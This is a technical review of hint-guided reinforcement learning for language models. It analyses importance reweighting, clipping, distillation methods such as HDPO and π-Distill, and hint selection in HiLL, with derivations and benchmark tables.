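The hint-free policy moves toward the token that the hint makes more likely, even though choosing it does not increase the reward. This bias could help when the hint leads to good choices, but it is closer to imitating the hinted policy than to correcting for the hint.

### Guide's ablation

Nath and colleagues found that training with their reweighted objective diverged after about 50 steps with PPO's clip and was stable without it. They explain that hinted rollouts tend to have small ratios, so the clip "artificially inflate[s] most token probability ratios" and makes the gradients unstable.

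The four cases don't support this explanation, at least for the objective as written. When the advantage is positive and the ratio is small, the minimum is the unclipped term, so nothing is inflated. When the advantage is negative, the clip replaces a ratio of 1/3 with 0.8, but the clipped term is constant, so its gradient is zero. The explanation would work if the code used the clipped ratio as a fixed weight on the log-probability. A small ratio would then become a weight of 0.8, and the update would push hard on tokens that are very unlikely without the hint.

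The unbounded case can't explain the difference by itself either, because a failure with a ratio of 7 has a weight of −7 with or without the clip. But the clip removes the gradient from successes that depart from the hint, which would otherwise push just as hard in the other direction. Only the failures remain, so the update keeps lowering the probability of tokens that the model normally prefers. This could plausibly destabilise training, but nobody has tested it. A test could log the gradient from each of the four cases in the steps before the divergence.

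Yao and colleagues found that the clip kept unweighted training from collapsing when samples were stale and no hints were used. Their ratios start near 1, so the clip works as intended, stopping updates to tokens whose probabilities have already moved far enough.

### Why OC-GRPO can keep the clip

Agrawal and colleagues report successful training with the clip in place. Because they take one update per batch, everything the clip removes is due to the hint. The two experiments differ in many other ways:

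| Setting | Guide | OC-GRPO-Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | GPT-4o's advice, without the solution path | Part or all of a reference solution |
| Hinted samples | Half of a problem's pool, and only when all eight plain rollouts fail | About half of the training prompts |
| Advantages | Computed over hinted and plain rollouts together | Computed separately for each prompt |
| Weights trained | No LoRA reported | LoRA adapters only |
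| Batch | 1,024 problems, 8 plain rollouts each, in two updates | 32 prompts, 16 rollouts each, in one update |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Sampling | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95 |

LoRA freezes the model's original weights and trains small added matrices, which restricts how the model can change. Agrawal and colleagues also cap the norm of each gradient at 1, which limits the size of a step, but a single huge ratio can still dominate its direction.

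Their sampling settings may matter as well. The largest ratios come from tokens that are rare with the hint, and top-p sampling discards many of those. If the hint's token has probability 0.96 with the hint, and the alternative has probability 0.04 with the hint and 0.7 without it, the model never samples the alternative, so its ratio of 17.5 never enters the update. Top-p sampling makes the update more stable this way, but it also breaks the support condition for exact reweighting.

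OC-GRPO's run is also much smaller. It used about 76,000 rollouts (four passes over about 1,190 prompts, with 16 rollouts per prompt). Guide had used at least 200,000 by step 50, even if each step was an update on only half a batch. OC-GRPO might diverge too if it ran for longer.

The two methods also use different hints, which makes them even harder to compare. Solution prefixes probably change the model's choices more than advice does, and so should produce more extreme ratios, yet the method that uses prefixes is the one that kept the clip. Agrawal and colleagues didn't report a run without the clip, and Nath and colleagues didn't vary the hint, the batch size or how they computed advantages in their clipping ablation. The two papers show that training with the clip can be stable or unstable, but they don't identify why.

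### Reshaping the ratios

Guide has another limit on the ratios. In an appendix, Nath and colleagues describe a reshaping factor based on LUFFY, a 2025 method by Yan and colleagues that mixes solutions from a teacher model with the policy's own rollouts. If the factor multiplies the ratio $w$ of a token, as their description suggests, the reshaped ratio is

$$\tilde w=\frac{w}{c+w}.$$

In LUFFY $c$ is a constant, which Nath and colleagues give as 1. In Guide it is the 90th percentile of the ratios in the response, so the code recomputes it for every rollout. If training differentiates $\tilde w$ with $c$ held fixed, the weight on the token's score $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is

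$$\frac{c\,w}{(c+w)^2},$$

which peaks at 1/4 when $w=c$ and falls toward zero on both sides. If the code instead treats $\tilde w$ as a fixed weight, it stays below 1. Reshaping therefore bounds the case that the clip leaves unbounded. With $c=1.2$, a failure with a ratio of 7 has a weight of about −0.12 instead of −7 (taking the advantage as −1), and a success with a ratio of 1/3 has a weight of 0.17.

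LUFFY also needs a denominator in the probability ratio for tokens from a teacher. It sets their old probability to 1, a convention *ADHint* adopted for its prefix tokens. The ratio then can't exceed 1, and the trainer doesn't need the teacher's probabilities.

Setting the old probability to 1 biases the update toward tokens that the teacher generates often. Suppose the teacher generates token A 80% of the time and token B 20% of the time, while the policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The correct ratios would be 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B, so each token would contribute 0.5 on average. With the old probability set to 1, A contributes 0.4 and B contributes 0.1. Teacher tokens with low probability under the policy also get very small weights, which is why LUFFY reshapes the weights. With $c=1$, reshaping reduces the weight of a token with probability 0.9 from 900 times that of a token with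 probability 0.001 to about 250 times.

A fixed $c$ thus favours rare tokens relative to common ones, and the result no longer estimates an expectation under the hint-free policy. Guide's percentile adds a different bias. It scales with the ratios, so a response in which every ratio is 0.1 gets the same weights as one in which every ratio is 1. The reshaping compares tokens within a response but discards how strongly the whole response depended on the hint, which the importance correction is supposed to measure.

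Both versions are milder than the clip in one respect, because they treat positive and negative advantages alike. They don't change the choice between two equally good tokens, whereas the clip moved it toward the hint.

Nath and colleagues tried the 70th, 80th and 90th percentiles and found that the 90th worked best. They describe the gains as modest and consistent but preliminary. They don't report whether their clipping ablation used the reshaping, so the stable run may still have had a limit on its ratios.

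### Affinity as a measure of instability

*Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines clipping and the spread of the ratios into a diagnostic score called Affinity. The paper's method, HINT, gives the model a one-sentence insight, ideally under 20 words, when all the model's rollouts on a problem fail. The model tries again with the hint, and the update uses the problem without it.

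The score first counts the tokens whose log-ratio is within a threshold $d$ of zero, roughly the range that the clip would leave alone. The effective update ratio, EUR, is the share of the total absolute advantage on those tokens. Update consistency, UC, is the standard deviation of their log-ratios, weighted by absolute advantage, so a higher value means less consistent updates. Then

$$\text{Affinity}=\text{EUR}\times\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\,\text{UC}}{d}\right).$$

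With $d=0.2$, a group with 80% of its advantage inside the range and a UC of 0.05 scores $0.8\times e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.49.

Affinity treats all tokens outside the clipping range alike, although only two of the four cases have zero gradient. A few failed attempts with ratios of 50 could dominate the update while barely lowering Affinity. A useless hint would score very well because it would leave every ratio at 1. Affinity therefore measures how little the hint disturbs the update, but does not measure whether the hint helps the model solve the problem.

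It is also unclear which ratios Wang and colleagues measured. Their formula uses the same prompt in the numerator and denominator. If that prompt omits the hint, the ratios start at 1 and Affinity tracks how far the policy moves after sampling, rather than the effect of the hint.

In a comparison of HINT, LUFFY and GHPO (which reveals part of a solution), EUR dropped sharply early in training for all three methods and then recovered, settling at a higher level for HINT. UC rose quickly and stayed high for LUFFY and GHPO but did not spike for HINT. HINT's Affinity gradually approached that of GRPO without hints.

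The entropy of the responses, a measure of their diversity, followed the same pattern. On hinted samples it averaged 0.188 for HINT and 0.123 for GHPO. On samples without hints it averaged 0.198 for HINT, 0.141 for GHPO and 0.203 for plain GRPO, so training with partial solutions seems to have made the model's responses less diverse even when it had no hint. This fits the idea that conceptual hints disturb the policy less. But the conceptual hints were presumably also shorter, and LUFFY trains on whole teacher solutions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a hint's content from the effects of its length and of how each method handles its ratios.

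A revised version by Wang and colleagues, in the Findings of ACL 2026, also uses Affinity during training. It multiplies the objective for each hinted group by the group's Affinity raised to a power of at least 1, so groups with unstable ratios count for less. The table gives average accuracy in percent on four mathematics benchmarks, measured without hints. BREAD is another method that reveals part of a solution.

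| Model | GRPO | LUFFY | BREAD | GRPO with conceptual hints | HINT with Affinity weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.9 | 40.8 | 39.9 | 42.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.0 | 30.0 | 30.4 | 32.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 11.9 | 11.8 | 12.1 | 12.8 |

Most of the gain over GRPO comes from the hints, and the weighting adds 0.7 to 1.6 points. The scores have no error bars, and the baselines changed a lot between the two sets of experiments. On the same benchmarks, plain GRPO on the 3B model scored 19.7% in the earlier set and 29.0% in the later one. LUFFY scored below GRPO on both Qwen models in the earlier set and above it in the later one. HINT had the highest average both times, but the change of setup moved the 3B baseline by more than the largest gap between training methods in the table.

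## Removing the hint without reweighting

The extreme ratios in Guide and OC-GRPO arise because the denominator is computed with the hint in context and the numerator without it. If the code leaves the hint out of both, every ratio is exactly 1 before the first update, and the clip works as it does in ordinary GRPO. A hinted success then gets full credit, as though the model had produced it unaided. This biases the update, because it treats samples from the hinted policy as samples from the hint-free one.

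### Imitation weighted by advantage

As before, let $p$ be the success rate without the hint and $q$ the success rate with it. Let $g_h$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over correct hinted responses, and $b_h$ its average over wrong ones. If the advantage is the reward minus $q$, the expected update is

$$q(1-q)\,g_h-(1-q)\,q\,b_h=q(1-q)\,(g_h-b_h).$$

The exact gradient of the hint-free success rate $p$ is $p\,g$, where $g$ is the average gradient of the log-probability over correct responses the model writes without the hint. The unreweighted update has no factor of $p$, so it does not shrink as problems get harder. It also averages over correct responses written with the hint instead of without it. In effect, it is supervised imitation of the hinted policy, with each response weighted by its advantage.

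For the tabular policy that succeeds 1% of the time without the hint and 50% with it, each right response contributes 0.99 to the gradient and each wrong one contributes 0.01, so the average is 0.5. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises the success rate without the hint to 1.6%, while the reweighted update raises it to 1.02%. The average gradient would still be 0.5 if the success rate without the hint had started at one in a million.

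The earlier example with three possible responses shows the bias. Without the hint, 90% of the model's successes used its own method, but with the hint, 98% followed the hint's solution. The unreweighted update therefore reinforces the hint's solution 49 times as often as the model's own, whereas the exact gradient gives the model's own solution nine times as much weight as the hint's.

This bias isn't always harmful. The verifier scores only the text, so a correct response is correct whichever prompt produced it, and a model that learns to write the hint's solution from the problem alone has learned something useful. But the model may also learn to write steps of that solution that it cannot derive without the hint.

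### The origin in STaR

Removing the hint before training is an older idea than GRPO. STaR, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues published in 2022, has a model reason its way to an answer and keeps the reasoning if the answer is right. If the answer is wrong, STaR gives the model the correct one and has it write reasoning that leads there, a step called rationalization. It then fine-tunes the model on the question and the reasoning, leaving the hinted answer out of the prompt.

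STaR trains only on successes, all with the same weight, so its expected update on a rationalized problem is proportional to $g_h$. This is maximum-likelihood training on the hinted distribution restricted to correct solutions. The expected update is zero when the hint-free policy matches that distribution.

Checking the final answer is a weak filter here because the model has already seen the answer and can pass by writing any argument and stating that answer at the end.

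### Unstable training

GRPO also trains on failures, and two groups found it unstable without reweighting. Nath and colleagues computed the ratios' denominators without the hint for Guide's hinted rollouts and saw significant instability in the training reward. They argue that the resulting ratios misrepresent the gradient along the sampled response. The lemma they use to support this fails in general, but the instability they observed doesn't depend on it.

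Agrawal and colleagues ran the same kind of update as an ablation of OC-GRPO. The gradient norm rose early in training, a gap in log-probabilities widened, and the reward eventually collapsed. They attribute this to giving the hint-free policy too much credit for successes that the hint made likely. Both papers report these runs only as training curves, so they don't show how far benchmark performance fell.

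Too much credit for successes would explain a bias more easily than a collapse. A log-probability can't rise above zero, so the pressure from successes fades as the model learns to write them. The pressure from failures has no such limit. Suppose a wrong token has probability $s$ without the hint and appears at some point in 10% of hinted rollouts, always with an advantage of −1. The average push on the token's score before the softmax is

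$$-s(1-s)\ \text{ in ordinary training},\qquad -0.1\,(1-s)\ \text{ with hinted samples}.$$

When $s$ falls to 0.0001, the ordinary push almost vanishes because the model hardly ever writes the token. The push from hinted samples is about 1,000 times larger, and it continues as long as the hinted policy writes the token. Training can therefore keep lowering the token's log-probability long after this has stopped affecting the model's behavior. Because the two contexts share weights, these updates can also damage other responses. This would fit the widening gap and the large gradients, although neither paper tested it. Discarding the hinted failures in a training run would be a simple way to check.

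The comparison with OC-GRPO also changes more than the importance weights. With one update per batch, every uncorrected ratio is 1, so the clip never acts. With the correction, the clip removes the gradient from tokens in failed responses that the hint made much more likely, which are the tokens that training would otherwise push down most persistently. OC-GRPO's stability could therefore come from the clip as much as from the weights.

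Removing the hint without reweighting doesn't always make training collapse. In the SAGE ablation by Liao and colleagues, it did worse than keeping the hint but still beat training without hints. SAGE's weak hints may have helped, but Guide's hints were also advice and its training collapsed, so hint strength can't be the whole explanation.

### Leaps and leftover references

In the problem about the roots of $x^2-5x+6=0$, suppose the hint reveals that the sum of their squares is 13. A hinted response might read, "The roots add up to 5, so the sum of their squares is 13." The conclusion is correct, but the response skips the step that justifies it, $5^2-2\times6=13$, which a model without the hint would need.

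The unreweighted update raises the probability of "13" directly after the statement about the sum of the roots. The model may memorise the answer to this problem. The update also trains it to jump from the sum of the roots to a number, and on a new problem there is no hint to supply the right one.

A hinted response can also mention the hint itself, as in "following the suggestion above", and the update then trains the model to refer to text that is no longer in the prompt. Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, saw signs of this while training tool-using agents. The hinted and hint-free policies consistently diverged very strongly on a few tokens that referred to the extra information, such as "hint". Penalising the model for using these tokens made little difference to final performance, so leftover references may be mostly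 cosmetic. Leaps are probably the more serious error, and they are harder to detect because they may contain no telltale words.

### Distilling the hinted model: HDPO

Imitating only the sampled tokens discards the probabilities the hinted model assigns to the alternatives at each position. Distillation uses the whole distribution. The same model serves as the teacher with the hint and the student without it, and the loss pulls the student's next-token probabilities toward the teacher's.

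Ding (2026), in *HDPO*, adds this loss to GRPO for all-fail groups. A training step runs as follows:

1. The model writes 16 responses to each of 32 bare problems, and GRPO computes its loss as usual.
2. For each problem with no correct response, the model sees ground-truth information, such as a worked solution, and writes new responses.
3. The code discards the new responses that are wrong.
4. At every token of a remaining response, it compares the model's next-token distribution with the ground truth in context to its distribution without it.

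With $h$ for the ground truth, the total loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{GRPO}}+\lambda\operatorname{mean}_t\,\mathrm{JSD}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,h,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

The teacher $\pi_T$ uses either the model's current weights ("drifting") or its initial ones ("frozen"). JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. To save computation, the code uses only the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, with a correction for the rest.

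Ding chose JSD so that the student would cover several of the teacher's strategies. However, its gradient is weak where the two roles disagree most. Consider a choice between two tokens, and let $u$ and $s$ be the teacher's and student's probabilities for the first, with midpoint $m=(u+s)/2$. The derivative with respect to the student's log-odds is

$$\tfrac12\,s(1-s)\left[\log\frac sm-\log\frac{1-s}{1-m}\right].$$

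For $u=0.9$, the gradient's size is about 0.13 when $s=0.3$ but only 0.003 when $s=0.001$. Maximum-likelihood training on the teacher's tokens would give 0.6 and 0.9. The factor $s$ acts much like the importance ratio, shrinking the gradient on tokens that the student almost never writes. HDPO therefore gives all-fail groups a nonzero gradient, but that gradient is smallest at the steps the model is least able to find.

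#### The bound on the gap

Ding also bounds how far apart the two roles can be. If changing the input from the student's context to the teacher's moves it a distance $\Delta(h)$, and the network's token scores change by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then every score changes by at most $L\,\Delta(h)$. Changing the scores by at most $d$ changes the distribution by a KL divergence of at most $d^2/2$, so at each position

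$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{teacher}\,\|\,\text{student})\ \le\ \frac{L^2\,\Delta(h)^2}{2}.$$

For a teacher with different weights, the same argument adds a term for the mismatch between the two models. The proof therefore shows that using the model as its own teacher gives a smaller upper bound on the gap, though Ding concludes that the gap itself is strictly smaller. The actual gap could be larger than with some other teacher, especially since, as Ding acknowledges, $L$ can be very large for a deep network.

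A finite gap also does not mean that the student can close it by reasoning. If the hint raises the probability of one of two tokens from 0.001 to 0.9, the KL divergence at that position is about 5.9 nats. The bound must then be at least 10, which is loose enough to allow the kind of jump in probability that revealing the answer produces.

When the penalty for drifting from a reference policy shrinks to zero, the best policy is the reference policy restricted to its correct responses. Sampling from the reference policy and keeping only the correct responses recovers this policy. On all-fail groups, the hint-free policy produces no correct samples, so Ding uses the hinted policy as the reference. As a result, HDPO, like STaR, trains the model toward the hinted policy's mix of correct responses rather than the hint-free policy's.

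#### Results

Ding trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for 2,000 steps and tested it on 2,048 math problems without hints. The table gives the best scores during training, in percent.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 65.2 | 77.5 | 82.3 |
| HDPO, frozen teacher, $\lambda=0.01$ | 65.2 | 78.1 | 82.2 |
| HDPO, drifting teacher, $\lambda=0.01$ | 65.1 | 78.6 | 82.7 |
| HDPO, frozen teacher, $\lambda=0.1$ | 63.0 | 78.1 | 84.0 |
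| HDPO, drifting teacher, $\lambda=0.1$ | 62.9 | 78.6 | 83.6 |

With the small $\lambda$, pass@1 is unchanged and pass@8 barely changes, falling slightly with the frozen teacher. Ding describes these gains as modest relative to the variation between runs. With the larger $\lambda$, pass@8 rises by 1.4 to 1.7 points, and Ding also found a gain on different hardware. But pass@1, which matters more to a user who wants one answer, drops by about 2 points. The likely reason, according to Ding, is that a small model spreads its probability over several strategies and executes each less reliably.

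### Training both roles: π-Distill

HDPO assumes that the model can already use the hint well. Penaloza and colleagues found that small models often can't, and their method, π-Distill, trains a teacher that sees the hint together with a student that has to succeed without it. The tasks, such as planning a trip or helping a shop's customer, require many tool calls. The hints are the sequences of actions from successful runs of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, without the reasoning behind them.

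The teacher generates all the rollouts, with the hint in context. Its own objective is the expected reward minus a penalty for diverging from the student, so it learns to succeed in ways that the student finds natural. The student's objective uses the same rollouts without the hint:

$$J_S=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,h)}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,h)}\,r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,h)\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

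Gradients flow only through the hint-free probabilities $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The full objective is $\alpha J_T+(1-\alpha)J_S$, where $J_T$ is the teacher's objective and $J_S$ is the student's. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives a hint-present update with an added penalty, and setting $\alpha=0$ trains only the student.

The student's reward term is the importance-weighted update. The KL term brings back unreweighted imitation, because its gradient is

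$$\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,h)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Every hinted rollout therefore gets an extra weight of $\beta$, whether it succeeds or fails. With $\beta=0.25$ and an advantage of 1, a token with a ratio of 1/3 has a total weight of about 0.58, and a token with a ratio of 0.001 has a weight of about 0.25 instead of almost nothing. The drawback is that the student can also imitate tokens from failed rollouts. With an advantage of −1, the second token still has a weight of about +0.25.

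The table gives success rates in percent on new tasks without hints, averaged over three random seeds. TravelPlanner has 45 training tasks and 180 test tasks, and τ-Bench retail has 500 training tasks and 115 test tasks.

| Method | TravelPlanner, Qwen3-4B | τ-Bench, Qwen3-4B | TravelPlanner, Qwen3-8B | τ-Bench, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL without hints | 25.1 | 15.2 | 27.5 | 23.9 |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek's reasoning, then RL | 26.4 | 23.3 | 32.3 | 29.1 |
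| π-Distill, student only ($\alpha=0$) | 28.5 | 25.3 | 40.7 | 31.1 |
| π-Distill, both ($\alpha=0.5$) | 33.8 | 22.6 | 41.1 | 30.6 |
| π-Distill, teacher only ($\alpha=1$) | 28.2 | 22.5 | 44.1 | 29.7 |

Every version of π-Distill beats reinforcement learning without hints. On the 8B model, every version also beats fine-tuning on the stronger model's full reasoning followed by reinforcement learning. No value of $\alpha$ is best in every case, and the differences between values are often smaller than the variation between seeds, which reached 7 points for $\alpha=0.5$ on TravelPlanner. The π-Distill results are also the best of several hint formats, a choice that the runs without hints didn't have.

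Training only the student worked best when the student and teacher began with little divergence between them. It did poorly when the untrained teacher performed worse with the hint than without it, because the student then had little worth imitating. When only the teacher was trained, the divergence quickly fell almost to zero in some τ-Bench runs, even with no penalty, because the teacher learned to ignore the hint. Training both was the steadiest choice, coming last in only one of 16 comparisons.

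Penaloza and colleagues also tested on-policy self-distillation, in which the student writes the rollouts without the hint and the hinted teacher only supplies target probabilities. This avoids the sampling mismatch and gives a signal even when every response fails. On the 8B model, it scored 37.5% on TravelPlanner and 27.3% on τ-Bench, below all three versions of π-Distill. Agrawal and colleagues point out that such methods have a weakness on very hard problems, where the teacher mostly supplies targets for incorrect attempts.

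### Which tokens to train on

Self-distillation from the student's own rollouts also fails when the student never does what the teacher would reward. In *EDGE-OPD*, Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues (2026) wanted Nemotron-3-Nano-4B to call itself "EdgeRunner AI" without the paragraph of instructions that gives it that name. The model almost never produces the name without those instructions, so they sampled half of the rollouts with the paragraph in context and removed it when computing the student's probabilities.

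They deliberately leave out the importance correction, since it would reduce the weight of the rare tokens that the hint is there to produce. Instead, they choose tokens by hint reliance, measured one token at a time:

$$e_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,h,y_{<t})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Only tokens with $e_t>0$ enter the loss. Each token's weight is its log-probability under the hinted teacher minus its log-probability under the student. This difference equals $e_t$ while the teacher and student have the same parameters. The importance ratio is then $e^{-e_t}$, so the two methods rank the tokens in opposite orders. The table compares the weights for two tokens in a successful rollout with an advantage of 1. Both tokens have probability 0.9 with the hint.

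| Update | Probability 0.3 without the hint | Probability 0.001 without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted | 0.33 | 0.001 |
| Unreweighted | 1 | 1 |
| EDGE-OPD | 1.1 | 6.8 |

Without hinted rollouts, the model never learned its new name through self-distillation. With hinted rollouts, it named itself correctly in up to 66.7% of answers to direct questions about its identity when the mask was not used, and in up to 58.3% when it was. The mask therefore did not help the model learn the name. Scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, used to check for lost ability, were too noisy to distinguish the variants. However, a further ablation that trained on different groups of tokens showed that the useful signal was in tokens with positive hint reliance.

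A name is a favourable case for the mask, because the model cannot work it out and has to memorise it. In mathematics, high hint reliance may indicate either a valuable idea that the model can learn to find or an answer copied from the hint. In the response that jumps to 13, the mask would keep "13" and give it a large weight. Lazaridis and colleagues recognise that the mask could amplify such shortcuts, and they test for this on mathematics problems with reasoning traces as hints.

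In distillation, a student without the hint can't match the teacher exactly if the hint contains information that the problem doesn't determine. The remaining loss is the information that the hint provides about the next token. This limit is easy to miss during training when each problem always comes with the same hint, because a large enough model can memorise the pairing and minimise the training loss without learning to find the missing step on a new problem.

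## Which hints carry over, and how often to give them

A hint can direct the model to a solution it might have written anyway, or supply a step it would never have found. The verifier rewards correct answers equally in both cases. Xia and colleagues measure the difference with hint reliance, and their method, HiLL (Hint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), trains a second model to write hints that keep hint reliance low.

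### Hint reliance and hint-free success

As before, let $P(y)$ be a response's probability given the problem alone and $Q(y)$ its probability with the hint, here both under the current weights. The response's hint reliance is

$$\ell(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,h)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\log\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}.$$

A reliance of zero means the response is equally likely with and without the hint. A reliance of 3 means the hint makes the response about 20 times as likely.

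HiLL averages reliance over the correct responses that the model writes with the hint. Call that average $\bar\ell$, and let $p$ and $q$ be the success rates without and with the hint. Xia and colleagues prove that

$$\bar\ell=\log\frac qp+\mathrm{KL}\big(Q_c\,\|\,P_c\big),$$

where $Q_c$ and $P_c$ are the hinted and hint-free distributions restricted to correct responses and rescaled to sum to 1.

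The proof is short. Every correct response has $Q(y)=q\,Q_c(y)$ and $P(y)=p\,P_c(y)$, so

$$\log\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}=\log\frac qp+\log\frac{Q_c(y)}{P_c(y)}.$$

Averaging over $Q_c$ leaves the first term alone and turns the second into the KL divergence. Since a KL divergence is never negative, $\bar\ell$ is at least $\log(q/p)$, and therefore

$$p\ \ge\ q\,e^{-\bar\ell}.$$

If the model succeeds half the time with the hint and the average reliance is 3, it must succeed at least 2.5% of the time without the hint.

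The bound can be loose. In the earlier example with three possible responses, the correct response that followed the hint had probability 0.001 without the hint and 0.49 with it, so its reliance was 6.2. The other correct response had a reliance of 0.1, but it made up only 2% of the hinted successes. The average reliance is about 6.07, of which $\log(q/p)$ accounts for 3.91 and the KL term for 2.16. The bound therefore guarantees a hint-free success rate of at least 0.12%, while the actual rate is 1%.

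Reliance is also minus the log of the sequence ratio, $P(y)/Q(y)$, at the current policy. HiLL therefore selects hints by the quantity that OC-GRPO uses, token by token, to weight its updates. The bound also follows from these sequence ratios. Their ordinary average over hinted successes is exactly $p/q$, which can't be less than their geometric mean, $e^{-\bar\ell}$. In the three-response example, the ordinary average is 0.02 and the geometric mean is 0.0023.

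### What the bound leaves open

Xia and colleagues take lower reliance as a stronger guarantee that success with the hint will transfer to the problem without it. But every quantity in the bound describes the policy before the update. For a given model and problem, $p$ is the same whichever hint the trainer chooses. A hint with lower reliance can give a tighter estimate of $p$, but the inequality gives no estimate of how much training on that hint will raise $p$.

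The tabular policy is a counterexample to the stronger reading. If there is one correct response, and the policy succeeds 1% of the time without the hint and 50% with it, its reliance is $\log 50$, or 3.9, and the bound is exact. Updating the policy with the hint present raises its success without the hint only if the two contexts share a parameter, but the reliance before training is 3.9 whether or not they do.

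Rearranging the inequality gives $q\le p\,e^{\bar\ell}$, which limits how much a low-reliance hint can help. Raising success from 1% to 50% requires a reliance of at least 3.9, and from one in a million to 50% requires at least 13.1. A useless hint has a reliance of zero, so a trainer that only minimised reliance would end up with hints that do nothing.

Reliance is more informative when two hints for the same problem produce the same success rate. Their $\log(q/p)$ is then equal, so any difference in reliance comes from the KL term. With the lower-reliance hint, the mix of correct solutions is closer to the mix the model produces without a hint. Under the overlap account from POPE and PrefixRL, this hint should transfer better because its rollouts should pass through states that hint-free rollouts also reach. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the bound doesn't prove it.

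The identity also holds at every step of training. If $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while reliance stays at 3, the lower limit on hint-free success rises from 2.5% to 4.5%. However, the hint-present update does nothing to keep reliance constant. In the tabular policy, reliance rises by the same amount as $\log q$. π-Distill's penalty on the teacher does address this by changing the policy, whereas HiLL changes the hint. The penalty discourages reliance because the KL divergence from the hinted to the hint-free policy is the average reliance over all hinted responses, right or wrong.

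#### Dividing by length

In practice, HiLL divides each response's reliance by its length in tokens to reduce the bias between long and short responses. The bound does not hold for this per-token number. If $q=0.5$ and all correct responses are like the earlier 500-token solution, with a reliance of 0.02 nats per token, each response's total reliance is 10 nats and the bound is about 0.00002. Using 0.02 instead of the total would give 0.49.

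Dividing by length also hides heavy reliance on the hint at a single decisive step. If the hint raises one token's probability from 0.001 to 0.9 and leaves the rest of a 1,000-token response unchanged, the reliance is 6.8 in total but only 0.0068 per token. In a 100-token response, the same change would give 0.068 per token. In mathematics, such a change may occur at the step that the model can't make without the hint.

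Some of the measured reliance on hints comes from how the hint is introduced. Xia and colleagues found that a phrase such as "Here is a hint to help you" led the model to write "Given the hint", which it is unlikely to write when the prompt contains no hint. They therefore put the hint directly after the problem instead. This lowers reliance but probably has little effect on whether the model can find the mathematical idea by itself.

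### A model that learns to write hints

HiLL starts its hint writer from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and trains it alongside the model that solves the problems. When all eight rollouts on a problem fail, a training step continues as follows:

1. The hint writer sees the problem, one of the failed responses and a reference solution. It writes four candidate hints of one to three sentences each.
2. The code rejects hints that break the required format, reveal the answer or a key intermediate calculation, or make the prompt too long. Each rejected hint gets a reward of −0.2.
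3. The solver writes eight responses with each remaining hint.
4. The code scores each hint on how likely it is to produce a mixed group and on the reliance of its correct responses.
5. The solver trains on the responses to the best hint, and the hint writer trains on the scores of all four.

With $\hat q$ for the fraction of the eight responses that are correct and $\hat\ell$ for the average per-token reliance, the reward for a valid hint is

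$$R(h)=\big[1-\hat q^{\,8}-(1-\hat q)^8\big]\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(\hat\ell,0)}{0.3}\right).$$

The first factor is the chance that a new group of eight would be mixed. It is zero if every response is right or every response is wrong. The exponential factor is the transfer term, which lowers the reward as reliance rises.

Suppose one hint gives four correct responses out of eight with a reliance of 0.1 nats per token, and another gives one correct response out of eight with a reliance of 0.02. Their rewards are 0.71 and 0.61, so HiLL uses the first. If the first hint's reliance were 0.2, its reward would drop to 0.51 and HiLL would use the second. When only one response is correct, the reliance estimate comes from that response alone, so choices between hints with similar rewards will be noisy.

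HiLL keeps the hint in context when it updates the solver, as SAGE does. Each hinted success therefore gets the full weight of its advantage, however much it relies on the hint. HiLL uses the importance ratio to choose among hints, but not to correct the gradient.

#### Results with and without the transfer term

Xia and colleagues trained on the same 15,000 problems as SAGE and took their baseline scores from the SAGE experiments. They also ran HiLL with a hint reward that ignored reliance. The table gives average accuracy (%) without hints on six mathematics benchmarks and two broader ones.

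| Model and test | GRPO | SAGE | HiLL without transfer term | HiLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics | 21.9 | 23.9 | 23.7 | 24.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, other subjects | 33.1 | 34.0 | 34.5 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, mathematics | 41.1 | 42.3 | 42.7 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, other subjects | 47.4 | 48.6 | 49.2 | 51.0 |

The transfer term raised mathematics scores by 0.9 points for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen. Qwen improved on every benchmark, while Llama dropped slightly on two. Reliance on hints stayed low during training when the reward penalised it, but rose otherwise. Xia and colleagues also tried other penalty strengths on Llama, and every setting beat the version without a penalty.

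These results support using reliance to choose hints, though the effect is small and the scores have no error bars. The penalty affected both how the hint writer was trained and which of its four candidates was chosen, and it made the hints shorter, with fewer mathematical expressions. Any of these changes could account for some of the gain.

HiLL and SAGE are also hard to compare because SAGE has the solver write its own hints, while HiLL uses a separate model that is much better at mathematics. Even so, HiLL without the transfer term scored slightly below SAGE on Llama, so a stronger hint writer doesn't automatically give better results.

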